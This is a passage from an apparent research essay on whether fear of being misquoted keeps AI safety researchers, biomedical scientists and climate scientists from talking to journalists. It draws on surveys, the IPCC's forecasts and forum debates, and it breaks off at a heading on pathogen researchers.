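Actions can reveal more about attitudes to the press than interviews do, as with the Future of Life Institute's closed conference in January 2015. About 70 researchers met for three days at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico. According to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the institute planned the meeting for at least six months without alerting the media, and afterwards it would not release a complete list of attendees.

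The organisers clearly believed that the researchers would say less with reporters in the room. It is hard to tell whether they were right, since nobody held the same meeting with reporters present. The rule against repeating what participants said also applied to the participants, so it protected speakers from colleagues, employers and funders as much as from newspapers. Scientists also hold closed meetings in fields that don't attract sensational coverage.

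The researchers had a better reason to distrust the press after the institute published an open letter calling for research on how to make AI robust and beneficial. The letter's language was mild and mostly optimistic, with a brief reference to "potential pitfalls". A longer companion document included a section on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. CNET and BBC News ran alarming headlines, and Popular Science accused news outlets of treating the letter as a call to protect humanity from machines. Neither CNET nor the BBC quoted any of the researchers who had worked on either document.

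Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who attended the conference and contributed to both documents, told Popular Science that the letter was partly meant to calm the hysteria journalists were creating. He complained that the popular press "goes for this really extreme angle of superintelligence", which was not a big worry for him and his colleagues. But the carefully worded letter produced more sensational coverage, which would have discouraged anyone who hoped that softening a concern would prevent a bad headline.

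Yet the people most involved kept talking. Selman gave his interview within days of the letter's release, as did Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, who was alarmed at how the media had interpreted it. Four months later, in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, Krakovna (2015) was still complaining that the media focused "relentlessly" on Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates. She directed readers to a review of what prominent AI researchers thought. But Krakovna had an organisation to promote and Selman had a letter to defend. The other attendees had less reason to put up with bad coverage, so their later behaviour would show whether it deterred anyone.

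The Popular Science writer was so keen to defend AI researchers against scaremongering that he presented superintelligence as a fringe concern which the institute wanted to explore without much urgency. After Musk pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, with the institute handling the grants, the writer added an update admitting that he had underplayed the institute's interest in acting on superintelligence. A researcher who takes the danger seriously could reasonably dislike both articles illustrated with a skeletal android and articles in which the writer explains that no serious scientist is worried.

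### Should AI safety workers talk to journalists?

People who work on AI safety often debate how to deal with the press on public internet forums. Katja Grace, who has led large surveys of AI researchers, described a common view among the people around her that journalists are frequently dishonourable and dangerous. On this view, one should speak to journalists only when one has specific information to publicise, stay off the record as far as possible, and keep returning to one's own agenda.

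If Grace describes her circle accurately, her account is clearer evidence of deterrence than anything in the academic interviews. Concern about catastrophe is also much more common in that circle than among AI researchers generally, so its members' caution would disproportionately keep worried people from speaking publicly. But Grace was giving her impression of a view to argue against it, and nobody has counted how many people hold it or act on it. Some of the most outspoken advocates on AI risk, including Soares at MIRI, belong to the same community.

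Her own policy is to talk to journalists as much as possible and answer their questions. She estimated that she had spoken to perhaps hundreds of them, on subjects including AI destroying the world, and could think of about two cases in which the result seemed unfair or unfriendly. She considered several explanations for why others fare worse. They may regard as lies what she regards as imperfect summaries. They may be less willing to accept a small risk of a hostile article, which doesn't trouble her much. Or journalists may be kinder to someone who trusts them. Since she did not know which explanation was right, she did not recommend her approach to others.

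Her first explanation matters for any attempt to measure misreporting through complaints, because two researchers can receive equally accurate coverage and only one feel misrepresented. Researchers used to precise technical writing may often complain about ordinary journalism.

Some of those who replied thought Grace had been mocked without noticing. They pointed to a New Yorker article that introduced Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, by mentioning his fedora and that he left school after eighth grade. Others brought up a New York Times article about the blogger Scott Alexander, which many in this community consider deeply unfair. One side took the article as proof that a reporter can mislead readers using only true statements, and that talking to such a reporter supplies more material. The other side replied that Alexander and the newspaper had broken off contact in a dispute over his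 privacy, and that the article would probably have included his answers to the criticism if they had kept talking.

These researchers fear looking ridiculous or disreputable, which is a different concern from exaggerated coverage. Newspapers could stop printing pictures of robot skulls and still embarrass a researcher by describing their hat.

A journalist who covers AI made the opposite case on the same forum, arguing that misquotation is rarer than people in AI safety think and that they can reduce the risk by choosing experienced specialist reporters. Even an article that misquotes a source, the journalist argued, may be better for that source's cause than the article the reporter would have written otherwise. In one CNN story about a suicide involving ChatGPT, a single anonymous former OpenAI employee connected the death to wider safety concerns. The journalist added that when careful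 people refuse to talk, reporters rely on company press officers and campaigners against regulation. Journalists benefit when more sources agree to talk, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

One reader objected that even if nine in ten statements are accurate, the tenth may be the most important, especially if the reporter has a political aim. The journalist answered that mistakes usually occur in the passages that get the least scrutiny and that sources care least about, such as a hurried explanation of how a language model works.

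The most practical suggestion came from a participant who often speaks to a reporter whose work they rate poorly. They advised sources to record the interview themselves, or ask for the reporter's recording, and to get permission to publish it. The source can then expose a misquotation the same day with little effort. A recording won't help with an unflattering description or a lurid headline. But researchers who say they stay silent for fear of misquotation, and who would still refuse an interview on these terms, probably have some other reason as well.

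## Does fear of being misquoted keep scientists in other fields from speaking?

The evidence on this question is better for other sciences than for AI, because social scientists have sent questionnaires about the press to thousands of researchers in those fields. In the best-known survey, nine in ten respondents saw a risk of being misquoted. Yet about two thirds had dealt with journalists in the previous three years, and few were unhappy with the result.

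Hans Peter Peters, a science communication researcher at the German research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich, published the survey with six colleagues in the journal *Science* in July 2008. They surveyed researchers in two fields that the media follow closely, stem cell research and epidemiology (the study of disease patterns in populations). Everyone in the sample had at least two relevant publications from 2002 to 2004, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Study: Scientists Leave the Ivory Tower* (2008). The team received 1,354 replies from France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Peters (2012), in *Scientific Sources and the Mass Media*, reports a response rate of 43% and no sign of a strong sampling bias.

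### Nearly everyone worries and few complain

The team asked respondents how important various motives were for accepting or refusing contact with the media. *Scientists' contacts with media mostly positive, survey reveals*, a news item from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, reports that 90% were concerned about the "risk of incorrect quotation" and 80% about the "unpredictability of journalists". Possible criticism from peers mattered to fewer of them (42%), and 39% hoped that media attention would improve their reputation among those peers.

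Of the surveyed scientists who had dealt with the media, 57% were mostly pleased with their latest appearance and 6% were mostly dissatisfied. The group as a whole tended to agree that the journalist had listened to them and explained their research well, and to disagree that the journalist had distorted their statements or left out important information.

When asked how media contact had affected their careers, 46% said the effect was mostly positive and 3% said it was mostly negative. A misquoted scientist can still benefit from the publicity, so the answers about the latest appearance are a better guide to how reporters had behaved. Even so, people often treat the career figures as a general verdict on journalists. Yong (2008), in *Scientists heart journalists?*, for example, presents them as scientists' overall opinion of their encounters with the press.

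The career benefits may also be smaller than the scientists believed. Peters cites a French study of researchers' annual activity reports, which found that communicating with the public had only small effects on careers, which tended to be positive.

Accounts of the survey differ on how many respondents had talked to the media. Yong says 69%, and Forschungszentrum Jülich said "more than two thirds" at the time, but Peters's later chapter gives 59%, which may be a mistake. Even if the lower figure is right, at least 49% of respondents must have worried about misquotation and talked to the media anyway.

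### How both answers can be true

Almost any scientist will agree that talking to a reporter carries a risk of being misquoted, even one who has never met a journalist. Asking respondents about their last interview is different because they can answer from memory of a particular event.

The survey offers some support for this explanation. Respondents were much less positive about science coverage in general than about coverage of their own work. Steve Miller of University College London, who co-wrote the survey, told CORDIS that he had often heard researchers talk about someone they knew who had a bad time with the media, and that the results surprised him. Such stories could keep researchers nervous even if most of them had good experiences.

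Yong suggests other reasons for the gap, some of which make the general pessimism look more reasonable. The worst science stories often come from unpublished work, whose authors were not in the sample. A reporter can also describe one study accurately and still mislead readers about the evidence as a whole, which would annoy other researchers in the field even if the study's author was satisfied.

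Peters thinks that many scientists have come to judge coverage more by the publicity and support it brings and less by whether it is exactly right. If so, the 57% who were pleased may not have been judging accuracy at all, and could include people whom reporters had misquoted harmlessly. This weakens the survey more as evidence that journalists are accurate than as evidence about deterrence, because scientists who don't mind small errors have little reason to refuse the next interview.

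A more serious problem is that only scientists who had dealt with the media could rate the experience. The rest, roughly a third of the sample, may include people who avoided reporters because they feared misquotation. However, a worry that nine in ten scientists share can't explain much of the difference between those who talk to reporters and those who don't. Senior scientists talked to reporters far more often than junior ones, even though they were about as worried about misquotation. Backreaction's *Scientists and the Mass Media* (2008), a blog post and discussion, quotes the *Science* article's finding that respondents' concerns had no significant correlation with their management role or number of publications, except that junior researchers were somewhat more worried about how the head of their department or organisation might react.

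### Who talks to reporters

Seniority and productivity best predicted how often a scientist dealt with the media, while beliefs and attitudes about public communication predicted it only weakly. Peters concluded that leading researchers now have to be ready to deal with the media, whatever they feel about it.

Sharon Dunwoody, Dominique Brossard and Anthony Dudo of the University of Wisconsin–Madison reached similar conclusions in a 2009 article, which the university summarised in *Science and media disconnect?* (2009). About a third of the scientists they sampled reported no contact with journalists in three years, a third up to five contacts, and a third more. Those who talked to reporters most were senior, highly productive researchers or administrators rather than mavericks. Dunwoody and Brossard had also worked on the 2008 survey, and the new article covered the same two fields, so the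 two are not fully independent. The three researchers also compared their figures with studies from the 1980s and found that the frequency of contact had barely changed.

The weak effect of attitudes is only limited evidence that fear doesn't keep scientists from speaking, because the number of interviews depends on both whether journalists call and whether scientists agree. If no reporter calls, a frightened junior researcher and a willing one will both have no interviews in these data. Refusals would be better evidence because they show how scientists respond when asked.

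Dunwoody and her colleagues found that scientists who had received training or a briefing on working with journalists were more likely to work with them. In the 2008 survey, 31% of respondents had attended some kind of communication workshop, but only 11% had trained specifically for the mass media, with higher shares in Britain and the United States. Training may make scientists less afraid of reporters. But universities may also train the people reporters already call, and scientists who are already willing to talk to reporters may be more likely to sign up. An experiment that offered training to a random half of a department could tell these explanations apart.

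Scientists may also respond to expected coverage before a reporter contacts them. Peters and his colleagues asked researchers whether scientists they knew had changed any of six kinds of decision because they expected publicity, including which questions to study, when to publish, and whether to present a paper at a conference. Of the respondents, 64% knew of at least one such case. Stem cell researchers reported more influence on the choice of questions and methods, and epidemiologists more on the choice of funders. Peters links these differences to public controversies over embryos and industry money.

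The question behind that 64% also covered scientists who were seeking good publicity, so the figure doesn't measure deterrence. A University of Wisconsin press officer told Peters that the geneticist Sean Carroll had switched from fruit flies to butterflies partly because butterflies would attract more public interest. Respondents were also describing their colleagues, so many of them could have been thinking of the same well-known case.

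### What journalists say about scientists who back out

The most direct support for deterrence comes from a European Geosciences Union press release, *Despite willingness to speak to the media* (2023). The union surveyed journalists in Europe and elsewhere about working with scientists, and nearly 60% believed that scientists fear being misquoted or misrepresented. According to the release's headline, journalists say this fear often keeps scientists who are willing to speak to the media from following through.

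These results show what journalists believe is on scientists' minds, because the union did not ask the scientists. The release doesn't say how many journalists replied. Its text also doesn't support the headline, which presents two separate results as cause and effect. Journalists said that scientists who didn't follow through lacked time, had other commitments, did not consider themselves experts on the subject, or were unable or unwilling to discuss unpublished findings. The release does not list fear of misrepresentation among these reasons.

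The journalists also reported that fewer than 20% of scientists had declined an interview when contacted. If that is roughly right, outright refusal is uncommon, and fear of the press could explain only some of those refusals.

Some scientists may be reluctant to speak because they wrongly believe that journals forbid them to discuss their work with the media before publication. Tom Parkhill, a freelance press officer, told the union that he had asked roughly 45 journals whether they objected to this, and only about 20% did. Better reporting would not remove this source of reluctance.

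Scientists and journalists disagree about how much control scientists should have over articles that quote them. According to Peters (2014), in *The Two Cultures*, scientists often ask to check these articles before publication, and many journalists refuse. Dudo, Anderson and Bunshee (2024), in *The state of science reporting in today's digital media landscape*, surveyed journalists and scientists who use SciLine, a service that matches reporters with experts. They suggest that setting clear expectations about how little influence scientists have over a story could improve the relationship. The scientists in this survey had already agreed to talk to reporters, so their frustration over control had not stopped them from speaking.

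### What predicts willingness to give an interview

Several teams have tried to predict which scientists will engage with the public. Most use the theory of planned behaviour, a psychological model in which people's intentions depend on whether they view an action favourably, whether they think others do it or approve of it, and whether they feel able to do it.

Poliakoff and Webb (2007), in *What factors predict scientists' intentions to participate in public engagement of science activities?*, found that three factors predicted scientists' intentions even after accounting for their past activity: a positive attitude, a sense that taking part was within their control, and a belief that colleagues also took part. They later explained in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, that their sample was 169 scientists. Many agreed that lack of time and money was a problem,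 but this did not influence their intentions.

Poliakoff and Webb also asked about fear, using statements such as "I am scared that I will not be taken seriously", but fear is not among the three factors they identified. That statement is about looking foolish, and the study covered all kinds of public engagement, so the result is only indirect evidence about fear of being misquoted by reporters.

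In a much larger study, *Understanding Scientists' Willingness to Engage*, Besley, Dudo and colleagues (2018) surveyed members of seven American scientific societies in 2015 and 2016. They analysed the answers of about 4,700 scientists with doctorates who worked at universities. Each scientist answered detailed questions about one form of engagement: talking face to face, giving media interviews, or communicating online. The analysis of media interviews covers 1,065 people from four of the societies.

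Most of the scientists were willing to give media interviews. On a scale from 1 to 7, the share who rated their willingness above the midpoint ranged from 53% in the chemistry society to 75% in the geophysical one. Between 11% and 21% rated it below the midpoint. These figures may overstate willingness, since only 6% to 16% of the scientists contacted in each society replied, and people who dislike public communication may have ignored a questionnaire about it. Besley and colleagues were more confident about the relationships between the answers than about the shares.

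The best predictors were past contact with the media and an expectation that the interview would be pleasant. One extra point on either scale roughly doubled the odds that a scientist would report greater willingness. Other factors mattered less:

| Factor | Change in the odds of greater willingness to give a media interview |
|---|---|
| Expecting a pleasant experience (per point) | 2.09 times |
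| More past contact with the media (per point) | 2.00 times |
| Being a man | 1.76 times |
| Thinking colleagues would approve (per point) | 1.15 times |
| Thinking engagement makes a difference (per point) | 1.14 times |
| Feeling short of time (per point) | 0.83 times |
| Feeling skilled at it (per point) | No clear effect |

Scientists who felt skilled at interviews were no more willing to talk to reporters than those who didn't. This complicates the case for media training, because it suggests that a lack of confidence doesn't explain why scientists avoid reporters. Training might still help by making interviews less unpleasant, since unpleasantness did affect scientists' willingness.

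None of this shows how much the perceived risk of being misquoted affects willingness to give interviews after accounting for other factors. Besley and colleagues asked about the harms of engagement, but they dropped those questions from the model because the answers overlapped too much with beliefs about whether engagement makes a difference. They list perceived personal risk among the subjects that deserve more attention. By an approximate measure, the full model explained a little under half of the variation in willingness to give interviews. Perceived risk could explain some of the rest, but the study doesn't estimate how much.

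Fear of misquotation may also be part of the strongest predictor, which is whether a scientist expects to enjoy the interview. A scientist who dreads a distorted article probably won't expect to enjoy it, but neither will one who is shy, finds reporters tiresome or would rather be in the laboratory, and the model can't separate these reasons. It also doesn't show that expecting a bad time causes reluctance, because they may both come from something else, such as a previous bad interview.

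More recent work suggests that the results depend on the field and country. *Predictors of media engagement* (Voicu, 2025), a survey of materials scientists in Germany, found that their willingness to deal with the media was "remarkably low". The opinions of relevant peers were the most significant predictor, though attitudes again mattered, as did perceived skill. In the American study, colleagues' approval had only a small effect on willingness to give interviews. The difference matters for AI because researchers who fear their colleagues' disapproval will not become much more willing to talk when newspapers improve.

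### How far this applies to AI researchers

Peters told Physics World that he expected his results to be "rather general" (*Quote me fairly, I'm a scientist!*, 2008). But the researchers also warned that survey results might differ in fields with more acute social controversy, such as climate science and evolutionary biology, according to a University of Wisconsin–Madison press release (*Scientists see bright side of working with media*, 2008). Surveys of climate scientists and COVID-19 researchers who faced hostility are a better guide to such fields.

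Controversy alone does not seem to spoil relations with the press. Stem cell research was the subject of a bitter public argument about human embryos at the time of the survey, yet its researchers were about as satisfied as the epidemiologists. Claims about catastrophic AI risk differ in being forecasts. A biomedical researcher misquoted about a study can point to the published paper. An AI researcher who says that extinction is possible but unlikely usually has no such document, so a headline that drops "unlikely" is harder to correct.

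Answering such questions also takes researchers beyond their own results. That is common in interviews. In a survey of 1,069 German researchers that Peters describes, 44% said their latest interview had been about general expertise on a topic or event, not about research or its applications. But someone who builds image-recognition software may feel much less qualified to discuss the end of civilisation than an epidemiologist does to discuss an outbreak. This researcher might decline for lack of expertise, as the geoscientists reportedly did, rather than out of worry about the headline.

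The high satisfaction among biomedical researchers therefore may not hold for AI researchers who talk about catastrophe. Katja Grace has also had a good experience with reporters, but she is one unusually willing person. Even if nearly all AI researchers feared being misquoted, that would show little about whether the fear deters them from speaking, since biomedical researchers were just as worried and mostly talked to reporters anyway.

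Employers' rules are another important difference. In the 2008 survey, 35% of respondents needed approval before talking to a journalist, and even among deans, directors and department heads, about a third did. Researchers in private or government-controlled organisations were generally less free to talk than those in universities. Besley and colleagues studied only university scientists, so their model does not cover company rules, but many leading AI researchers work for companies.

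Most of the biomedical researchers knew or expected that approval would be easy to get. Peters explains that research organisations usually want publicity, and that the approval rules exist mainly to keep interviews from harming the organisation's interests. An interview about a promising treatment rarely harms them, but an AI company has more reason to hesitate when an employee wants to tell a newspaper that the company's products could lead to a catastrophe.

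## Did hostile and distorted coverage make climate scientists more cautious?

Climate scientists resemble AI researchers who worry about catastrophe more closely than biomedical researchers do. They make forecasts, some of them frightening, that nobody can check for decades, and critics have accused them of alarmism since at least 1989. Several researchers have argued that climate scientists understate the danger, but they attribute this much more to professional habits and political attacks than to press exaggeration.

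### The Schneider quotation

In 1989 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider described to Discover magazine what he called a "double ethical bind". He and his colleagues had to tell the whole truth as scientists, including every doubt and caveat, but as human beings they also wanted to reduce the risk of disastrous climatic change, which required public support and therefore media coverage. So they had to "offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements" and say little about their doubts. He said that no formula could solve this and that each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, which he hoped meant being both.

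Schneider wrote in a 1996 reply in APS News, the American Physical Society's newspaper, that critics almost always left out that last sentence. He was answering the economist Julian Simon, who had quoted him there as saying that scientists "should consider stretching the truth", which Schneider had never said. Simon told the editor about the mistake after the issue was printed, but his corrected version still left out the context.

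The Economist later used the remark against Schneider too, after he criticised Bjørn Lomborg's book *The Skeptical Environmentalist*. Its quotation, reproduced in *Sorry Stephen* (Loder, 2010), starts after Schneider's commitment to telling the whole truth and leaves out the "double ethical bind".

Simon and The Economist misreported Schneider while using an old quotation to win an argument, not while reporting on an interview with him. They did not silence him. He debated Simon on Australian television in 1995 and was still arguing in public shortly before his death in 2010. He advised other scientists to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to write at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who doubted a quotation could look up their full views. AI researchers who talk about catastrophe could follow the same advice.

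Schneider was unusually committed to public debate, so his persistence doesn't show how colleagues reacted to seeing him attacked. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues suggest in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that such attacks may have led some scientists to understate their results for fear of being attacked too.

### Hansen and "scientific reticence"

In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), James Hansen, a climate modeller at NASA, argued that reticence was preventing scientists from communicating the threat of a large rise in sea level. He thought this reticence might result from the scientific method, because success in science depends on scepticism. He considered caution generally a virtue, but dangerous when delay could make the damage irreversible.

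He also had a personal reason to think that outspoken scientists suffer for it. In *James Hansen: Business As Usual Will Cause Catastrophic Sea Level Rise* (2007), he recalled that after he published a 1981 paper on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and criticised specific parts of the paper. In a later book he added that scientists fear "crying wolf" more than "fiddling while Rome burns". His explanations for scientists' caution include their training, their funders and the embarrassment of a failed warning, but not misquotation.

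Hansen's main evidence was that other experts were less alarmed than he was, and they may simply have disagreed with him. He had suggested that the sea could rise by 5 metres this century. Researchers who had studied the upper limits of sea level rise responded on RealClimate (2008), a blog run by climate scientists. They thought it reasonable to consider very high rates, but "problematic" to present an untested hypothesis as a supported theory. A news article on BioEd Online reported that Hansen's impatience with caution had dismayed other scientists.

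### Did the predictions turn out too mild?

Brysse and colleagues gathered studies that compared earlier predictions with later observations, so that their evidence wouldn't depend on one scientist's opinion of the others. Most of the predictions came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

| What the IPCC predicted | What happened |
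|---|---|
| Sea level rise of less than 2 mm a year (2001 report) | 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 |
| Decline of Arctic summer sea ice (models in the 2007 report) | Faster than in any of the models |
| Warming (the three reports after 1990, taken together) | In line with the predictions |
| Warming (1990 report) | Less than predicted |
| Sea level rise (1990 report) | Less than the median prediction |

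The IPCC overestimated some changes in its first report, but its later predictions were mostly about right or too low. Brysse and colleagues call this "erring on the side of least drama". They also describe gaps in research on extreme outcomes. Frozen ground holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere, yet none of the IPCC's projections included the extra warming that would result if thawing released it. In one large modelling experiment, there was a nearly 5% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the planet by more than 8°C. The IPCC's 2007 report did little to explore the consequences of such warming, and the most thorough study of the effects of high climate sensitivity considered only 4°C of warming.

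These comparisons cover only a few quantities, and some of the studies use much of the same data. On their own, they also can't show that scientists softened their predictions, because the scientists may have believed what they predicted.

Brysse and her co-author Jessica O'Reilly interviewed scientists between 2008 and 2011, and two of the scientists described something closer to softening. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, said that for many climate scenarios scientists' best guesses "were actually worse than those in the report". He attributed this to scientists' need to protect their credibility. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who had contributed to two IPCC reports, said each report had underemphasized the more extreme possibilities. He thought one reason was that the fossil fuel industry had "absolutely vilified" Ben Santer, a lead author of the 1995 report,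 and that this had made later authors more careful.

Harris was describing an attack by an industry. Brysse and colleagues doubt that such attacks are the main cause of scientists' caution, because the caution is international, while the worst attacks took place in the United States. They think the main cause is that scientists value restraint and distrust anything that provokes emotion, so they demand more evidence for dramatic conclusions than for others.

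Their best support for this comes from the 1980s, when many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, even though no industry had a stake in the debate. Dale Russell, a palaeontologist who took part, wrote that his colleagues favoured whichever explanation met "the principle of minimum astonishment". If the same habit makes climate scientists cautious, they would remain cautious even if newspapers always quoted them accurately.

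RealClimate (2019) was unconvinced, arguing that the examples instead show that scientists prefer numbers to qualitative reasoning and should attach better caveats to predictions that depend on particular conditions. It added that the idea of reticence conveniently lets people dismiss any scientist who contradicts an exciting doomsday story. Similarly, someone convinced that AI researchers are hiding their worries could treat a sceptic's sincere disagreement as more evidence of fear.

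### NASA's failed ozone warning

The clearest case of the press making scientists more cautious concerns the ozone layer. On 3 February 1992 NASA warned in a press release that a major ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. Its researchers had found high levels of chlorine monoxide, a chemical that helps destroy ozone. But the late winter was warmer than expected, the clouds needed for the reactions did not form, and no hole appeared.

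Conservative newspapers attacked the warning. The Washington Times called it "the cry of the apocalyptic" and accused people at NASA of creating panic for ideological reasons. The Wall Street Journal called the episode another blow to NASA's credibility. A scientist at another government agency implied that the warning was "Chicken Little research". An unnamed NASA spokesman then said NASA would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

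Bad publicity deterred NASA, which planned to say less in public after the criticism. But the newspapers were criticizing NASA for its own alarming forecast, which did not come true. They had not exaggerated a cautious remark. A researcher who gives a date for an AI catastrophe takes a similar risk, and being quoted accurately would increase it.

### Language borrowed from opponents

Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2015. In *Seepage*, they argue that people who deny or minimise climate change have influenced how scientists themselves think and write, even while the scientists were rebutting them. According to the summary in Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Seepage*, they suggest three psychological mechanisms:

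- **Stereotype threat.** Scientists who know that people call them alarmists play down the danger to avoid fitting the stereotype.
- **Pluralistic ignorance.** When a minority view gets too much attention, members of the majority wrongly conclude that they are outnumbered and hesitate to speak.
- **The third-person effect.** People think persuasion works mainly on others, so scientists may not notice its effect on themselves.

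The press plays an important role in pluralistic ignorance because journalists help decide which views get attention. But the climate coverage at issue made the danger seem smaller than most scientists thought it was. Frequent stories about killer robots would have the opposite effect, making unworried AI researchers feel outnumbered. Stereotype threat fits the complaint about AI coverage better, since such stories could make worried researchers anxious about sounding sensational.

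Lewandowsky and colleagues tested their idea on the supposed "pause" in global warming, a period of slower warming that began around 1998. Opponents of climate policy had been talking about a pause for about a decade, and the media had picked up the term. Scientists then adopted it too and wrote many articles explaining the slowdown. They had paid much less attention to an equally long period of unusually fast warming that ended in 2007.

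Richard Betts of the UK Met Office objected that short-term variability "did receive a lot of attention in the 1990s" (quoted in HotWhopper's *Seeps and scams part iii richard betts*, 2015). He added that the rapid warming after 1992 had needed little explanation, because the cooling from the Mount Pinatubo eruption was wearing off. In *Voices from the climate community on "seepage"*, Lewandowsky replied that Betts had considered the wrong period and that the eruption could not explain all of the 15-year trends.

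Lewandowsky also quoted several papers that presented the slowdown as a puzzle, including one that described it as "challenging the prevailing view" that human activity causes warming. Yet every paper on the pause concluded that greenhouse warming was continuing, and he acknowledged that the dispute was mostly about wording and scientists' motives. The seepage therefore changed, at most, how scientists framed their findings.

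The most useful evidence in this exchange comes from Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, because few scientists have admitted under their own name to softening what they say. Dessler said people had attacked him for his public statements, and that he couldn't help but think this caused him to "water down what I say". However, he said this after reading a paper that predicted the effect, and he blamed the attacks rather than reporters misquoting him. Lewandowsky himself thought that attacks add to existing caution. Scientists are "reticent to begin with", he told Inside Climate News for its article *Climate Denial Takes a Toll on Scientists—and Science*.

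### What scientists did after being attacked

In 2023 the campaign group Global Witness published a survey of 468 scientists worldwide who work on climate topics. According to its note for participants, it emailed invitations to a list of contacts and collected the answers through the polling company YouGov. Scientists who had suffered abuse may have been more likely to reply, so the survey is better evidence of how they reacted to abuse than of how common abuse is.

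Of those who replied, 183 (39%) had experienced online harassment or abuse because of their climate work. PBS's *39% of Climate Scientists Report Online Harassment* (2023) reports that about half of these scientists had felt anxious and 48% had been less productive. According to Global Witness's *Global Hating* (2023), 41% (about 75 people) said the experience had made them less likely to post about climate on social media, while 23% (about 42) said it had made them more likely to.

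This is evidence that hostility deters some scientists, but only from posting on social media, where most of the abuse took place. The survey doesn't show whether the more reluctant scientists posted less, or whether those who spoke up more made up for the difference.

In survey results accompanying an article by Fazackerley (2023), 73% of scientists who appeared in the media at least once a month had suffered abuse, compared with 12% of those who never appeared. Media exposure probably attracts abuse. But the figures also imply that roughly 44 of the scientists surveyed had suffered abuse and still appeared at least once a month. The survey would have missed anyone who had left the field, and it could not show whether scientists who rarely appeared had once done so more often.

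Individual scientists describe both pulling back and continuing to speak out. Helene Muri, a Norwegian climate scientist who has received death threats, told VICE News (*Sexist Internet Trolls Are Targeting Women Climate Scientists Now*) that she had become "a little bit more cautious" and no longer took every opportunity, though she still spoke to journalists about once a week. The environmental economist Shouro Dasgupta said he and others would "double down". Mark Maslin of University College London told Fazackerley that he would stay on Twitter and answer conspiracy theories with evidence, while Doug McNeall, a statistician at the Met Office, had blocked or muted many accounts because years of arguing were harming his mental health.

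Some scientists decline invitations for tactical reasons. Stefan Rahmstorf, a prominent German climate scientist, told Times Higher Education for its article *German researchers' dilemma over new attack on climate science* that public debates with climate change deniers were counter-productive, because a lay audience would favour whoever spoke better. A count of declined invitations would include him even though he speaks to journalists.

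More recent research has focused on advocacy, meaning campaigning for particular policies. *Climate change engagement of scientists*, a 2024 survey of 9,220 scientists from all fields, found that 29% had engaged in climate advocacy and that fear of losing credibility was one of the barriers. Fewer than 4% of the 250,000 scientists emailed took part, and UC San Diego's *Climate crisis survey reveals scientists willingness to act and barriers to action* acknowledges that people already involved in the issue may have been more likely to respond. For *Advocacy*, Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025) interviewed 47 climate scientists, who worried that advocacy could compromise their impartiality and lead to accusations of biased science. A scientist with this worry might explain a forecast to a reporter but refuse to say what governments should do about it.

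### Climate scientists who speak often

Many climate scientists speak in public. In *Public communication by climate scientists what, with whom and why*, Entradas, Marcelino and colleagues (2019) found that those who publish the most research often speak publicly, mainly out of personal motivation rather than for any outside reward. The biomedical surveys showed a similar link between productivity and media contact. Scientists who speak often may still soften what they say.

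Scientists who expect their work to be distorted may also hold back their doubts rather than their fears. *Communicating science in public controversies* describes a representative survey of 123 German climate scientists. Most thought the public should be told more clearly about the uncertainties in climate science, but they did not actively tell journalists about them. They also feared that the public would misinterpret their results or interest groups would exploit them.

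If those fears explain why the German scientists kept quiet about uncertainty, then expecting distortion made them sound more certain than they were. Expecting the same bad coverage can therefore have opposite effects on two scientists, leading one to leave out the worst case to avoid sounding alarmist and the other to leave out caveats so that opponents can't use them.

### Sea level in the IPCC's 2007 report

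Official assessments matter more to governments than most interviews do, and the 2007 IPCC report is the best-documented case of one that may have been softened. Its authors had to predict how far the sea would rise by 2100. That depended partly on how fast the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica would slide into the ocean, and new observations had shown sections of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than the models indicated.

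Brysse and colleagues describe four options open to the IPCC authors. They could use the unreliable models and add caveats, present several rough estimates and discuss how credible each was, or publish a figure as a probable minimum. They could also count only what they could calculate reasonably well, such as the expansion of warming water, and assume that ice flow would stay roughly constant. They chose this last option and published a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres for sea-level rise, with a caveat about what it left out. Soon afterwards, individual scientists produced estimates as high as two metres.

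Several authors later told interviewers that they had made the best judgement they could with the information available. Some newer methods had not yet passed peer review. Critics replied that the range suggested a smaller rise than was likely. Brysse and colleagues point to the IPCC's rules for handling uncertainty and to who was in the group. They suspect that scientists avoid drama more when they write an assessment together than when they work alone, because the group has to reach a consensus.

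None of these explanations involves fear of press coverage, and friendlier coverage would not have given the IPCC authors a better model of the ice. The explanations also leave open whether the authors avoided the higher figures because the figures were alarming or because they could not calculate them properly. One test is whether IPCC authors are equally ready to leave out poorly understood processes that would make a forecast milder. If they are, a preference for solid numbers is enough to explain the 2007 range. If they mainly leave out processes that would make a forecast more alarming, Brysse and colleagues are probably right about the bias.

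## What happened to biologists who spoke about dangerous pathogens?

Like AI researchers, and unlike climate scientists, biologists who study dangerous pathogens warn about a danger that may come from their own laboratories. If one of them says that a new virus could kill millions of people, reporters will ask why anyone made it.

In the best-documented case, a virologist complained that the press had exaggerated a danger, though he had described it in much the same terms himself. Some scientists seem to have kept quiet during the COVID-19 pandemic, but they had more to fear from politics and abuse than from misquotation.

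### The "doomsday virus"

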